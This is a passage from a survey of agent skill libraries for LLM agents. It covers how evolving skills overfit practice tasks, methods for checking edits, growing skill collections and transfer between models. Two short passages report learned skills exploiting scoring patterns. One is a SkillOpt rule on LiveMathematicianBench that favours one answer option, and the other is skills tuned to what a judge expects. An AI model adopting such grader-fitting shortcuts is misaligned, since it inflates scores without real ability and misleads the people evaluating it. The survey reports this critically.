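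Cho and Park tested 17 models on short Python problems, and 13 of them retrieved skills often enough to compare. On three samples of 80 problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, the simple comparison and the RAE disagreed about whether skills helped or hurt in 14 of 39 cases. In ten of these, the simple comparison showed a gain where the RAE showed a loss. On a second benchmark, HumanEval+, they disagreed in three of 13 cases, and each time the simple comparison showed a loss where the RAE showed a gain. The selection effect can therefore make skills look better or worse than they are.

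The most dramatic difference between apparent gain and RAE is less impressive than it looks, because the apparent gain is unreliable. On one sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an apparent gain of 46.2 points and an RAE of −23.1. The RAE is based on 78 tasks, on which the library turned one failure into a success and 19 successes into failures. The apparent gain compares those 78 tasks with the only two on which the model retrieved nothing.

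SkillsBench's average gain is free of this selection effect because it counts every run, whether or not the agent opened a skill.

A negative RAE doesn't prove that the skills themselves were bad. Cho and Park repeated the MBPP+ test with a search tool that never returned anything. Overall accuracy still fell by 10.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 15.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 15.8 and 17.9 when the tool returned real skills. Most of the drop apparently came from having a search tool at all. These two models lost a correct answer after retrieving a skill in 85 runs, and in 58 of those a GPT-5.5 annotator found no sign that the model had used the skill in its answer.

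The models were mostly small or old, with reasoning turned off, and they answered without running their code. The library held nine basic techniques, such as binary search, which the models probably knew already. These losses are therefore a poor guide to what current agents would do on long tasks with specialized skills. The measure applies to any agent if the tasks are also run without the library.

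## Skills rewritten after practice and tested on new tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested each skill on the tasks it came from, which doesn't show how well such skills work on new tasks. This matters most for skill evolution, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a skill based on results from practice tasks. Each rewrite can add something that helps with all tasks of that kind or only with the practice tasks. In a controlled comparison from September 2026, most skills that improved on the practice tasks also helped on new tasks, but usually by less. Researchers call this shortfall skill overfitting.

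### The practice loop

In skill evolution, the agent first attempts a batch of practice tasks using the current skill. A language model reads the trajectories, looks for the causes of failures and proposes an edit. The edit is kept or discarded, usually based on how the agent performs with the new version, and the loop repeats. After a set number of rounds, the method freezes the skill, and the agent uses it on every later task. Agentic Context Engineering edits its playbook in a similar loop but does not test an entry before adding it.

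One trajectory is weak evidence for editing a skill. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) points out that trajectories mix useful steps with irrelevant and failed ones, so a method should look for patterns across several runs.

To improve a skill document, *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has an agent attempt 40 practice tasks at a time. A second model reads the results in groups of eight and suggests additions, deletions and replacements. By default, SkillOpt applies at most four of these edits at once, because a full rewrite could erase rules that work. It then runs the agent on separate validation tasks and keeps the new version only if the score rises. SkillOpt also shows the second model recently rejected edits to prevent repeat suggestions.

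The table compares SkillOpt with four other methods.

| Method | How it edits | How it decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | Makes a few changes to one document | Requires a higher score on validation tasks |
| EvoSkill | Diagnoses failures, then creates or revises one skill folder | Keeps a fixed number of versions with the best validation scores |
| Trace2Skill | Writes a patch for each trajectory and merges the patches | Removes duplicates and resolves conflicts, without a validation run |
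| SkillGen | Compares successful and failed attempts | Subtracts the tasks a version breaks from those it fixes |
| GEPA | Revises a prompt or other text after reading trajectories | Keeps every version that no other version beats in all respects |

SkillOpt and EvoSkill both report gains on new tasks. Yang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, and SkillOpt had the best or joint best score in all of them. With GPT-5.5 in plain chat, it raised the average score over six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%.

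*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) raised Claude Code's accuracy on questions about US Treasury bulletins from 60.6% to 67.9% by combining skills from several runs. More practice did not clearly help, as accuracy was 65.8% after practice on 24 questions and 64.5% after 36. Alzubi and colleagues suggest diminishing returns or mild overfitting, but the difference is only about three test questions.

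### Training gain, test gain and retention

A good score on new tasks doesn't reveal how much of the improvement in practice carried over. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measure this with three quantities:

training gain = practice score with the skill − practice score without it

test gain = test score with the skill − test score without it

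retention = test gain − training gain

Suppose an agent without a skill passes 40% of practice tasks and 30% of test tasks. With an evolved skill, it passes 60% and 38%. The training gain is 20 points and the test gain is 8, so retention, the test gain minus the training gain, is −12 points. The skill helps on new tasks, but less than it did in practice. Subtracting 60% from 38% would give −22 points, but 10 of those points come from the test tasks being harder even without a skill.

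Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it has a positive training gain and negative retention, and harmful if its test gain is below zero. They compared the five methods in the table and a one-shot skill, which the model writes once and never revises. Qwen3-Coder-480B was both agent and editor throughout. The six benchmarks cover spreadsheets, software bugs, scientific visualizations, clinicians' questions, and R programs for clinical trials and for bioinformatics. Most had 40 practice tasks and 20 validation tasks. The test tasks stayed hidden until each method had produced its final skill.

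### How much of the gain carried over

Of the 36 final skills, 21 had a positive training gain. On the test tasks, five of those kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Four of the five that kept it all were marginal. Three, all for clinicians' questions, met that standard by 0.4 points or less, and the fourth had a training gain of only 0.4 points.

The next table gives the results in percentage points for two benchmarks on which every skill improved in practice.

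| Method | Spreadsheets: training gain | Spreadsheets: test gain | Spreadsheets: retention | Bugs: training gain | Bugs: test gain | Bugs: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot skill | 10.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| SkillGen | 12.5 | 5.0 | −7.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| Trace2Skill | 12.5 | 10.0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| SkillOpt | 25.0 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
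| EvoSkill | 17.5 | 2.5 | −15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| GEPA | 5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5.0 |

The one-shot skill lost 5 points on both benchmarks even though it was never revised after failures, so rewriting can't explain the whole shortfall. Harder test tasks may leave less room for any skill to help, and chance plays a part, since 5 points is two tasks out of 40. On software bugs, the evolved skills had an average retention of −4 points, slightly better than the one-shot skill. On spreadsheets their average was −10, which is better evidence that repeated rewriting fitted them to the practice tasks.

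Ten of the 36 skills led to lower scores on the test tasks than using no skill. Overfitting explains few of these losses, because eight of the ten had not improved scores on the practice tasks either. Accepting only skills that beat using no skill on both practice and validation tasks would have ruled out all ten, but also some useful skills, including SkillOpt's for software bugs.

SkillOpt had the highest test score among existing methods on spreadsheets and software bugs, but with its skill for R programs, the agent passed only 15% of practice tasks, compared with 42.5% without a skill. In SkillOpt's own paper, by contrast, the method never lowered a score. The two studies used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so a method that works in one setting may not work in another.

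### A fix that covers too much

In round 2 of its practice on R programs, SkillOpt added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist and that tables have the right numbers of rows and columns. The agent's score rose by 2.5 points on practice tasks and 10 points on test tasks.

By round 9, the skill included an instruction to create summary files when required. SkillOpt replaced this with an instruction to create a summary file for every task. The practice score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

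Failed tasks can show that the agent sometimes forgets a required summary, but they give no evidence about tasks that don't ask for one. The new rule to write a summary applies to those tasks too, so the agent does unnecessary work on them and may neglect the required output.

Practice can hide this harm if most practice tasks need the file. In an invented example, 36 of 40 practice tasks need a summary, and the agent forgets it in three. The new rule fixes those three and breaks one of the four tasks that don't need a summary, so the score rises by 5 points. If only 20 of 40 new tasks need a summary, the rule would fix about two tasks and break five at the same rates.

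A general rule isn't necessarily harmful. The round 2 checks also applied to every task, but they suit almost any job that produces files, whereas a particular column name or output path suits only some. Piao and colleagues found other skills that hard-coded such details or applied one checklist to every task without saying when to use it.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the two edits are illustrations, and they did not count how often the pattern occurred. A 5-point drop is only two of the 40 R test tasks, which could be chance. Overly broad rules are a plausible cause of overfitting, but the study doesn't establish how much of it they cause.

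### Reading a skill instead of running it

A model might be able to detect overfitting in a skill's text without running any tasks. Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the finished skills from their text alone. The rating gave the most weight to whether a skill describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes details of particular tasks. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills for the same benchmark, the skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score.

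This result overstates the judge's accuracy because the pairs include the guide that Piao and colleagues developed as a remedy, which had the best test score on every benchmark. On spreadsheets, the judge rated that guide above all six other skills. The judge's ratings matched the test results in only seven of the 15 pairs without the guide, about what guessing would achieve. Agreement was higher on the other benchmarks.

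The judge did poorly at predicting the effects of single edits. Across 45 proposed edits, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual change in test score was 0.39 on spreadsheets and about zero on R programs. It predicted that both of SkillOpt's edits above would do harm, but it was wrong about the general checks. Test scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, so even a good judge would not have reached a high correlation. The practical advice is still to run an edit before keeping it.

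### A fresh skill for every task

Piao and colleagues propose a remedy called Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), which keeps only a guide to writing skills. For each new task, a model reads the guide and the task's prompt, files, tools and documentation, then writes a skill for that task. The agent uses the skill once and discards it, so the skill can include a task-specific detail, such as a column name, without making it a rule for later tasks.

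The guide has six parts, covering how to:

- read a task
- choose tools and sources
- write a procedure
- check the result
- trace a failure
- repair the output

During practice, the model traces each failure to one part of the guide and edits only that part. On benchmarks that score tasks as pass or fail, GSO keeps an edit only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | No skill | Best existing method | GSO |
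|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 40 | 27.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| R programs, clinical | 17 | 58.8% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| R programs, bioinformatics | 23 | 43.5% | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Software bugs | 40 | 17.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| Clinicians' questions | 40 | 23.9% | 32.4% | 36.7% |
| Scientific visualizations | 20 | 58.3% | 61.4% | 70.0% |

GSO has the highest score on all six benchmarks, and some of its leads are large even for test sets this small. But GSO makes an extra model call to write each skill, checks the output and may retry once, which the other methods don't do. The retry alone could account for part of the lead. The main comparison also doesn't test the original human-written guide, so we can't tell from it whether practice improved the guide.

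GSO's results differ from those for self-generated skills in SkillsBench, where writing a skill before the task lowered scores. The model that writes a GSO skill sees the task's files and documentation as well as its instruction, and the agent loads the skill before starting the task. These differences in setup may matter more than the guide itself.

On five benchmarks, GSO gained much more on the test tasks than in practice. On visualizations, it scored 5.0 points below the no-skill baseline in practice and 11.7 points above it on the test. Perfect generalization would give a retention near zero, so something besides good generalization must have contributed to these differences. On clinicians' questions, GSO's retention was −5.2 points, so its guide counts as overfit by the paper's definition.

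### Counting what an edit breaks

Several other groups keep lasting skills and try to make edits to them safer. *SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits how many tasks an edit may break, because a higher average can hide new failures.

SkillBoost groups failures by cause and finds the part of the skill responsible for each group. It then writes four alternative edits to those parts, some more cautious than others. It accepts an edit only if the edit fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks fewer than a set limit. It rejected one spreadsheet edit, which expanded a rule from 87 to 150 lines, because the edit fixed 20 tasks but broke 23.

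On the spreadsheet test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0% without a skill, 70.4% with SkillOpt and 82.5% with SkillBoost. SkillBoost's score fell to 75.7% when Lin and colleagues accepted the edits that did best on previously failed tasks without checking whether they caused new failures on other tasks.

Lin and colleagues also report the test score minus the practice score for 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The differences range from −3.8 to +2.5 points for SkillBoost and from −26.7 to −0.6 for SkillOpt. Measuring retention would also require subtracting the same difference for an agent without a skill, so these figures can't show that SkillBoost has eliminated overfitting. They can still be used to compare the two methods, because that correction would be the same for both on the same model and tasks. SkillBoost retained more than SkillOpt in 19 of the 20 combinations.

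SkillBoost's published procedure checks edits on the same tasks it uses for practice. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which describes tests of both SkillOpt and SkillBoost, the checking cases also came from the agent's practice. Such a check catches an edit that makes the agent fail tasks it used to complete, but a rule that suits every practice task will pass even if it fails on other tasks.

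*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) instead starts with narrow rules and broadens them only when tests support it. When the agent fails a task, a model that knows the correct answer writes a narrow fix, and SkillCommit keeps the fix only if the agent can then solve that task. It then tries the fix on tasks that produced similar fixes. If several fixes seem to work for the same reason, a model combines them into one broader rule. SkillCommit accepts the broader rule only if the agent can solve every original task with it, and otherwise narrows the rule or keeps the separate fixes.

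In one series of legal tasks, a rule had grown to cover five source cases. SkillCommit tried three times to extend it to a sixth, but each version failed at least one case, so the five-case rule stayed in use.

He and Yang's results show why counting new failures matters. On 100 questions about airline baggage rules, ExpeL's lessons and SkillCommit's rules each corrected 24 mistakes. But ExpeL also introduced eight new mistakes and SkillCommit introduced none, so ExpeL scored 88% and SkillCommit 96%. On questions about basketball contracts, SkillCommit scored 71.1%, compared with 48.9% without its final check on combined rules and 28.9% with no skill.

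The method needs reliable answers to practice tasks, and it can test a rule only on cases it has already seen. If every source task needs a summary file, a rule to always create one would pass. He and Yang acknowledge that passing on these cases doesn't prove the rule works in every other case it is meant to cover.

### More practice on the same kind of task

An edit can also pass its check because the checking tasks look too much like the practice tasks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvoReg*, ran SkillOpt for eight passes through 80 spreadsheet tasks, with validation-based stopping turned off. After each pass, they tested the skill on two sets of 40 new tasks. Both sets required similar spreadsheet edits, but the workbooks in one set had more sheets, links between sheets and merged cells.

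| Skill | Validation tasks | Familiar workbook structures | More complex structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 28.3% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| After one pass | 65.8% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| After four passes | 54.2% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| After eight passes | 59.2% | 61.7% | 37.5% |

Between the fourth and eighth passes, the score rose on workbooks with familiar structures but fell by 9 points on more complex ones. The validation score also rose, so it did not reveal the decline. The version with the best validation score came after one pass and scored 11 points below the peak on complex workbooks. Validation tasks should therefore include some that differ from practice in ways the agent is likely to meet later. These data come from a single run of skill evolution, and after eight passes the skill still scored triple its starting score on the complex workbooks.

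SkillEvoReg adapts its remedies from neural network training. It hides random parts of the skill while the agent practises and the model proposes edits, so that new rules depend less on the exact wording of old ones. It restores the hidden parts before the skill is used. When an edit makes the skill much longer or more complicated, a model merges, rewrites or deletes nearby material. SkillEvoReg also alters a task that the agent can already do, in a way that might expose a weakness in the new rule, and compares the old and new versions of the skill on the altered task.

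On spreadsheets, the final test score after eight passes was 47.0% with ordinary SkillOpt and 59.3% with SkillEvoReg. SkillEvoReg's final skill was also shorter, at 2,341 tokens compared with 6,060. Hiding parts of the skill reached 57.5% by itself, and controlling its growth reached 55.5%. The check with altered tasks changed nothing in this run, although it found 12 faults across all the experiments.

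SkillEvoReg did worse than SkillOpt on LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, finishing at 30.2% against 36.4%. Nie and colleagues traced most of SkillEvoReg's late decline to one answer option, which states that a stronger result can be proved and was correct for 92 of the 217 test questions. SkillOpt had repeatedly strengthened a rule favouring this option, while SkillEvoReg had condensed the repetition.

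A rule like this improves the test score without making the agent better at mathematics. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can't reveal the problem because they share the pattern. The same shortcut may explain part of the gains that SkillOpt and SkillBoost report on this benchmark. SkillBoost, for instance, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 28.6% to 76.0%.

### Gains on every held-out group

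*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports more encouraging results with SkillPivot, a method that looks for the step at which a failed attempt stopped making progress. A stronger model continues from there, and if it succeeds, SkillPivot compares the failed and successful endings to identify what the skill lacks. This avoids changing instructions that had worked up to that point. A model then checks the revised skill for dropped rules and for advice that fits only the failed tasks.

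Feng and colleagues divided ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools, into six groups of 238. Qwen3-32B practised on one group at a time, and after each group the researchers tested the updated skills on all six. The skills improved the model's score on every group it had not yet practised on.

The next table averages these gains in percentage points and applies Piao and colleagues' definition of retention.

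| Groups used for practice | Average gain on those groups | Average gain on the remaining groups | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.49 | 1.15 | −2.34 |
| Two | 2.39 | 2.03 | −0.36 |
| Three | 3.82 | 4.49 | +0.67 |
| Four | 5.25 | 2.11 | −3.14 |
| Five | 5.82 | 0.15 | −5.67 |

By this measure, four of the five versions were overfit, although all five helped on average. After practice on five groups, the gain on the remaining group was 0.15 points, indistinguishable from no change. The paper's headline improvement, from 53.2% to 59.4%, comes after practice on all six groups, so it includes no unseen group.

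SkillPivot's gains also depend on a model much larger than the agent, which may not be available, to continue the failed attempts. That model completed 56.2% of them, while the agent, Qwen3-32B, completed 37.4% when it continued them itself. The review seems less important, since accuracy was slightly higher without it in some groups. Feng and colleagues expect the review to matter more as edits accumulate, which is plausible, but Piao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt a model's judgment of an edit it hasn't run.

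*EvolvingBrain* (2026) tested transfer more broadly. Its agents built skills from six themes in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world for scientific investigations, and used them unchanged on 30 tasks from two other themes. The skills improved success on the new themes with every model. On average, success was 12.4 points lower on the new themes than on the familiar ones with the skills, and 14.4 points lower without them, so the gain from the skills was about 2 points larger on the new themes.

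## Skill collections built up over a long series of tasks

Skill evolution ends with a frozen skill, but an agent in daily use can add skills after every task, so its collection keeps growing. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* found no benchmark up to May 2026 that tracked a skill over many rounds of feedback. A benchmark from August 2026 showed that agents usually do better when they carry experience from one task to the next, but agents that kept their history and feedback without writing skills improved about as much. Collections also accumulate skills that agents rarely use, and deleting those improves performance slightly further.

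### A hundred tasks in a row

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from existing benchmarks to build five series of 100 tasks each, ordered from easy to hard. A language model judged, for sampled pairs of tasks, whether doing one would teach something useful for the other. Within each difficulty level, tasks judged useful for many others come early.

The finance series, for example, begins with a task to find a company's cash holdings in a table. Task 35 asks for a company's growth over a year, and task 81 asks for a program that calculates the cost of capital from several data files. An agent that learns early to match the right row, year and unit can use that knowledge in all three tasks.

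For each task, the agent sees the instruction and a list of its skills, does the work, and then receives a score with feedback. It can create or revise skills before the next task.

Later tasks in a series are harder, so scores within the series can't show whether the agent is learning. Guan and colleagues therefore also ran every task independently, clearing the agent's history and skills each time. The difference between the two scores shows how much the agent gained from its earlier work. The table gives average scores out of 100, first for independent runs and then for the series.

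| Field | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 29.7 → 42.4 | 37.9 → 61.4 | 42.2 → 63.1 | +19.0 |
| Mathematics | 10.0 → 20.0 | 67.0 → 74.5 | 66.0 → 65.2 | +5.6 |
| Finance | 13.5 → 18.5 | 43.5 → 49.5 | 41.4 → 44.2 | +4.6 |
| Office work | 23.1 → 30.8 | 71.8 → 72.3 | 70.7 → 74.2 | +3.9 |
| Law | 28.6 → 28.0 | 58.5 → 62.9 | 55.6 → 59.5 | +2.6 |

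Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 7.1 points on average. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 8.4 points, GPT-4o 7.0 and Opus 6.1. Healthcare accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the other four fields gained only 4.2 points on average.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how the tasks are scored. On healthcare questions with a single exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86%, which seems too large a gain to come from better medical reasoning alone. One of the model's finance skills contains a warning against reporting only cash when the judge expects cash plus short-term investments. That advice is useful in this benchmark, but a real employer might want the cash figure.

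### History without skills

An agent working through a series of tasks keeps its history and feedback as well as its skills. To separate their effects, Guan and colleagues added a condition in which the agent kept its history and feedback but could not write skills. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus this way in law, finance and healthcare. Adding skills did not improve the average score. Counting only tasks with valid answers, the average was 46.9 for independent runs, 58.5 with history and feedback, and 58.2 with skills as well.

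Skills may have helped with some kinds of task. On questions with an exact answer, agents with skills did better than agents with history alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but in four of those five the lead was a single question. On open-ended questions, agents with history alone did better in five of six comparisons. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills can make an agent stick too closely to its earlier solutions.

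The experiment doesn't include an agent that keeps its skills but loses its history, as most agents do when they start a new session. The results therefore show that skills add little for an agent that still has its past work and feedback, but they don't show how much skills would help an agent without that history.

### Many skills, little reuse

Over the five series, GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. In mathematics, GPT-4o wrote 97 skills for 100 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex used its smaller collection more often on later tasks. There were many opportunities for reuse, since 69.5% of tasks, as judged by an automatic matching method, needed at least one core skill that an earlier task had also needed. Guan and colleagues report reuse for each collection as a whole, so it is unclear whether the earliest skills stayed in use.

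A language model also rated the skills. GPT-4o's skills averaged 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's averaged 7.94. A skill scored zero if a formatting error would stop it from loading, so part of the difference may come from formatting rather than content. Each collection received only one rating, so the ratings can't show whether the skills got better or worse over the series of tasks.

One of GPT-4o's skills, `date-range-filter`, is an example of a skill too narrow to reuse. Its few lines of code select trading data from a start date up to the day before an end date. Its description limits it to trading tasks, so an agent filtering company reports by date has little reason to open it. If another trading task included the end date, the code would drop that day. Even when the skill fits, the model could write the same lines without it. Guan and colleagues don't trace whether GPT-4o reused this skill,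 but a collection of such skills would grow with almost every task and rarely help.

GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a broader skill from similar finance work, with steps that apply to most questions about financial tables. The skill has the agent identify the figure, period and unit required, compare the candidates in the table and the text, and check the order of the years before answering.

### Learning skills for tasks that need them

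*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) uses 20 tasks, chosen so that an agent passed at most half of its attempts without a skill and succeeded at least once with a human-written one. Each task has two to six versions that need the same procedure with different inputs. A model writes a skill after seeing one version, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses that skill on all of them. This tests how well a model learns a skill for one type of job, rather than how a collection develops over many jobs.

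The agent passed 10.2% of attempts without skills and 74.5% with human-written ones. The table shows how much of that gap each learning method closed, averaged over six models that wrote skills.

| Method | Feedback before the final version | Pass rate | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | None | 30.4% | 32% |
| Self-feedback | The model's own review of an attempt with the skill | 31.1% | 33% |
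| Teacher feedback | Answers from a teacher who can see the human-written skill | 27.5% | 27% |
| Skill Creator | Automated checks of the written skill | 27.3% | 27% |

Zhong and colleagues report that the best method closed about 45% of the gap. That figure matches the result for one-shot skills written by Sonnet 4.6, which reached 38.8%. This was the best of 24 combinations, so luck probably contributed. A typical learned skill closed between a quarter and a third of the gap.

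Even one-shot skills tripled the pass rate, although in SkillsBench, skills written before any attempt had lowered scores. The tripling was on tasks chosen because the agent usually fails them, which left more room for a skill to help.

Teacher feedback did poorly on average, even though the teacher could see a good skill. The agent used only 60% of the skills written this way, compared with 84% of those from Skill Creator. Yet in a longer test with Sonnet 4.6 on office documents and scheduling, accuracy rose steadily over four rounds of teacher feedback. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. A model reviewing its own work has no new information about the correct procedure, so more rounds can make the skill worse. This longer test covered only three tasks, and few users have a teacher who already knows the answer.

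### When learned skills helped and when they hurt

Learned skills helped most with clear, repeatable procedures. On tasks such as filling in court forms and writing offer letters, the agent passed none of its attempts without a skill and 31% to 54% with learned skills, depending on the method. In software engineering, the pass rate rose from 8% to 35–39%.

On travel planning, the pass rate fell from 40% without a skill to between 3% and 17% with learned skills. On sorting messy files, it fell from 33% to between 8% and 14%. Zhong and colleagues attribute such losses to rigid skills constraining the agent on open-ended tasks. This is plausible, but the baselines come from only five and six attempts, with two successes each, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

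The distinction between clear and open-ended tasks also has exceptions. Learned skills raised the pass rate on writing Chinese poems from zero to as much as 33%. Calculating a weighted GDP figure has a definite procedure, but that helps only if the model gets the procedure right. The pass rate on this task was at most 17% with learned skills, compared with 83% with the human-written skill.

### Why stronger models did not write better skills

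In both the Claude and Gemini families, the smallest model wrote the least useful skills, but the largest did no better than the middle one. Across the four methods, the pass rate averaged 26.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5's skills, 31.1% with Sonnet 4.6's and 31.0% with Opus 4.6's.

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models tended to write more precise and more rigid instructions. One task was to find the distance between earthquakes and the edge of a tectonic plate. Opus wrote a skill that hard-coded the Pacific plate, the column names and the map projection. Sonnet's skill checked several possible names to find the right column. Opus's skill covered more of the points in the human-written skill but failed on versions of the task with a different plate or projection.

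Fixed details in a skill sometimes help. On a task about counting objects in a video, skills from teacher feedback specified a working threshold for matching images, and the agent passed 53% of attempts, compared with 40% using the human-written skill and 20% using skills from the other methods. The threshold worked across versions of the task, whereas the tectonic plate changed between versions.

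Rigid details probably explain only some of the failures. Across all methods, the agent did about as well on new versions of a task as on the version the skill came from, so most skills were not fitted too closely to their example. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the skills more often left out part of the procedure that every version needed. Showing the model more examples didn't fix this. When Sonnet wrote one-shot skills for office tasks, the pass rate was 57% with one example, 23% with three and 28% with five, perhaps because the skills became broader and less specific.

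### Duplicates, contradictions and skills nobody retires

If an agent writes a skill after most tasks and never removes any, it will store the same lesson several times in different words, and some lessons will conflict. For example, it might save a `date-range-filter` skill that excludes the end date, then later save a rule to include it, without recording when each applies. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the accumulated defects of such a collection "skill technical debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that someone must eventually repair.

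In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to manage a skill collection. Their agent attempts the same machine-learning competition 100 times, or the same graphics-chip program 50 times, and records lessons as skills along the way. The table shows the average relative gain over a collection that only grows, across three OpenAI models and both kinds of task.

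| Rule | What happens to a skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The harness removes it if the agent hasn't picked it in five attempts in a row | 4.1% |
| Promotion | If it has contributed to a new best result, it can become a standing rule in every prompt | 3.0% |
| Merging | A model combines it with an older skill of nearly the same meaning | 2.2% |

These gains are small, but each rule helped with every model on both kinds of task. An unmanaged collection improved results by 2.1% over no skills, so deleting unused skills added more than the collection had. In the competitions with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, deletion left 31 skills at the end instead of 312. This model benefited most from upkeep, probably because it read six or seven skills per attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Luna and Sol read fewer than two.

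Merging can erase the detail that made a skill useful. In one competition, a skill recorded that a particular line of code needed one more closing bracket. After three merges, only general advice about balancing brackets remained. When the error came back at attempt 79, the agent read the merged skill, left the faulty line unchanged and failed again. Promotion can leave a standing rule in the prompt after the agent has dropped the solution the rule was written for. One rule about improving a particular type of model stayed in the prompt after the agent had switched to a neural network that did better.

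Tam and colleagues cleared the collection before each new task, so deleting unused skills was safer than it would be in daily use. A skill that goes unused for five attempts at the same problem probably doesn't help with it. But an agent that prepares tax returns once a year would lose its tax skill within days under the same rule.

There is less evidence from varied tasks. *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes a travel-planning test of AutoRefine, a system that learns from its own runs. Without regular deletion and merging of entries, its pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%, its collection grew to 4.5 times the size, and the measured use of its entries fell from 0.71 to 0.08. *SkillOps* found that cleaning up a collection helped agents that rely heavily on searching it, but could have no effect on other agents or interfere with their own repairs. Over a short series of tasks, upkeep may also use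 more resources than it saves.

### Deciding what gets in

A harness can also stop bad skills from entering the collection. In the revised version of *AutoRefine*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each new entry instead of deleting or merging entries. The entry must improve results on the failures that prompted it without causing failures in a set of related tasks that had succeeded. After 60 travel-planning tasks, the agent passed 89% to 91% of held-out tasks, with no net loss on tasks it had already solved. In a separate comparison, removing the entry test lowered success by 16 points. These results are better evidence that a growing collection can remain useful, though only for one kind of task.

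*SELM* (2026) tests skills on entry and caps the number it keeps. It retires skills with low usefulness scores to a "graveyard", from which they can't return under the same identity.

A rise in the overall score is weak evidence that a new skill helps. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent whose skills tell it what to store from long conversations. A rule based on the overall score accepted six of 12 proposed skills. The collections with these additions later scored an average of 1.4 points lower across three benchmarks, although they did better on one of them. A single skill's contribution is also hard to measure. With 314 test questions, the researchers could estimate it only to within about 4 points. Few agents could test hundreds of skills this way, so for most of them a crude sign such as lack of use may be the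 only practical guide.

A skill's value also depends on the task. In one of these collections, the most useful skill stored new facts. It added 8.4 points on conversations but appeared to lower the score on Wikipedia questions, though that loss could be due to chance. When the researchers hid skills that made it harder to find relevant memories for the Wikipedia questions, scores improved for all six collections they tested, by 2.1 to 8.6 points. They hid the fact-storing skill in five of the six. Deleting it would have hurt the agent on conversations, so an agent that does several kinds of work may need to turn skills off for some tasks without deleting them.

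## Skills written for one model and used by another

A skill's value depends on the model using it as well as on the task. Developers often write and test a skill with a leading model and then run it on a cheaper one. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, found that in six of eight tests, skills that helped a strong agent made weaker agents perform worse than they did with no skill. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, concluded nearly the opposite, that weaker models benefit from skills more consistently than the best models do. Studies with more skills suggest that neither pattern holds generally.

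### Steps that a skill leaves unstated

Lan and colleagues took public skills that already worked for a strong agent and gave them unchanged to weaker ones. They used Anthropic's spreadsheet skill for SpreadsheetBench, a set of requests from online forums; a finance skill and a text-search skill for OfficeQA, which asks for figures from US Treasury bulletins; and two data-analysis skills for DABench, which asks questions about data files. The strong agents, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, gained 1 to 9 points.

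The table shows the weaker agents' pass rates. The last two columns give the results after EvoSkill and Lan's own method revised the skills.

| Tasks | Weak agent | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
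| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| DABench | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The six losses range from 6 to 12 points. The two losses on OfficeQA, which has only 70 test tasks, amount to six and five tasks.

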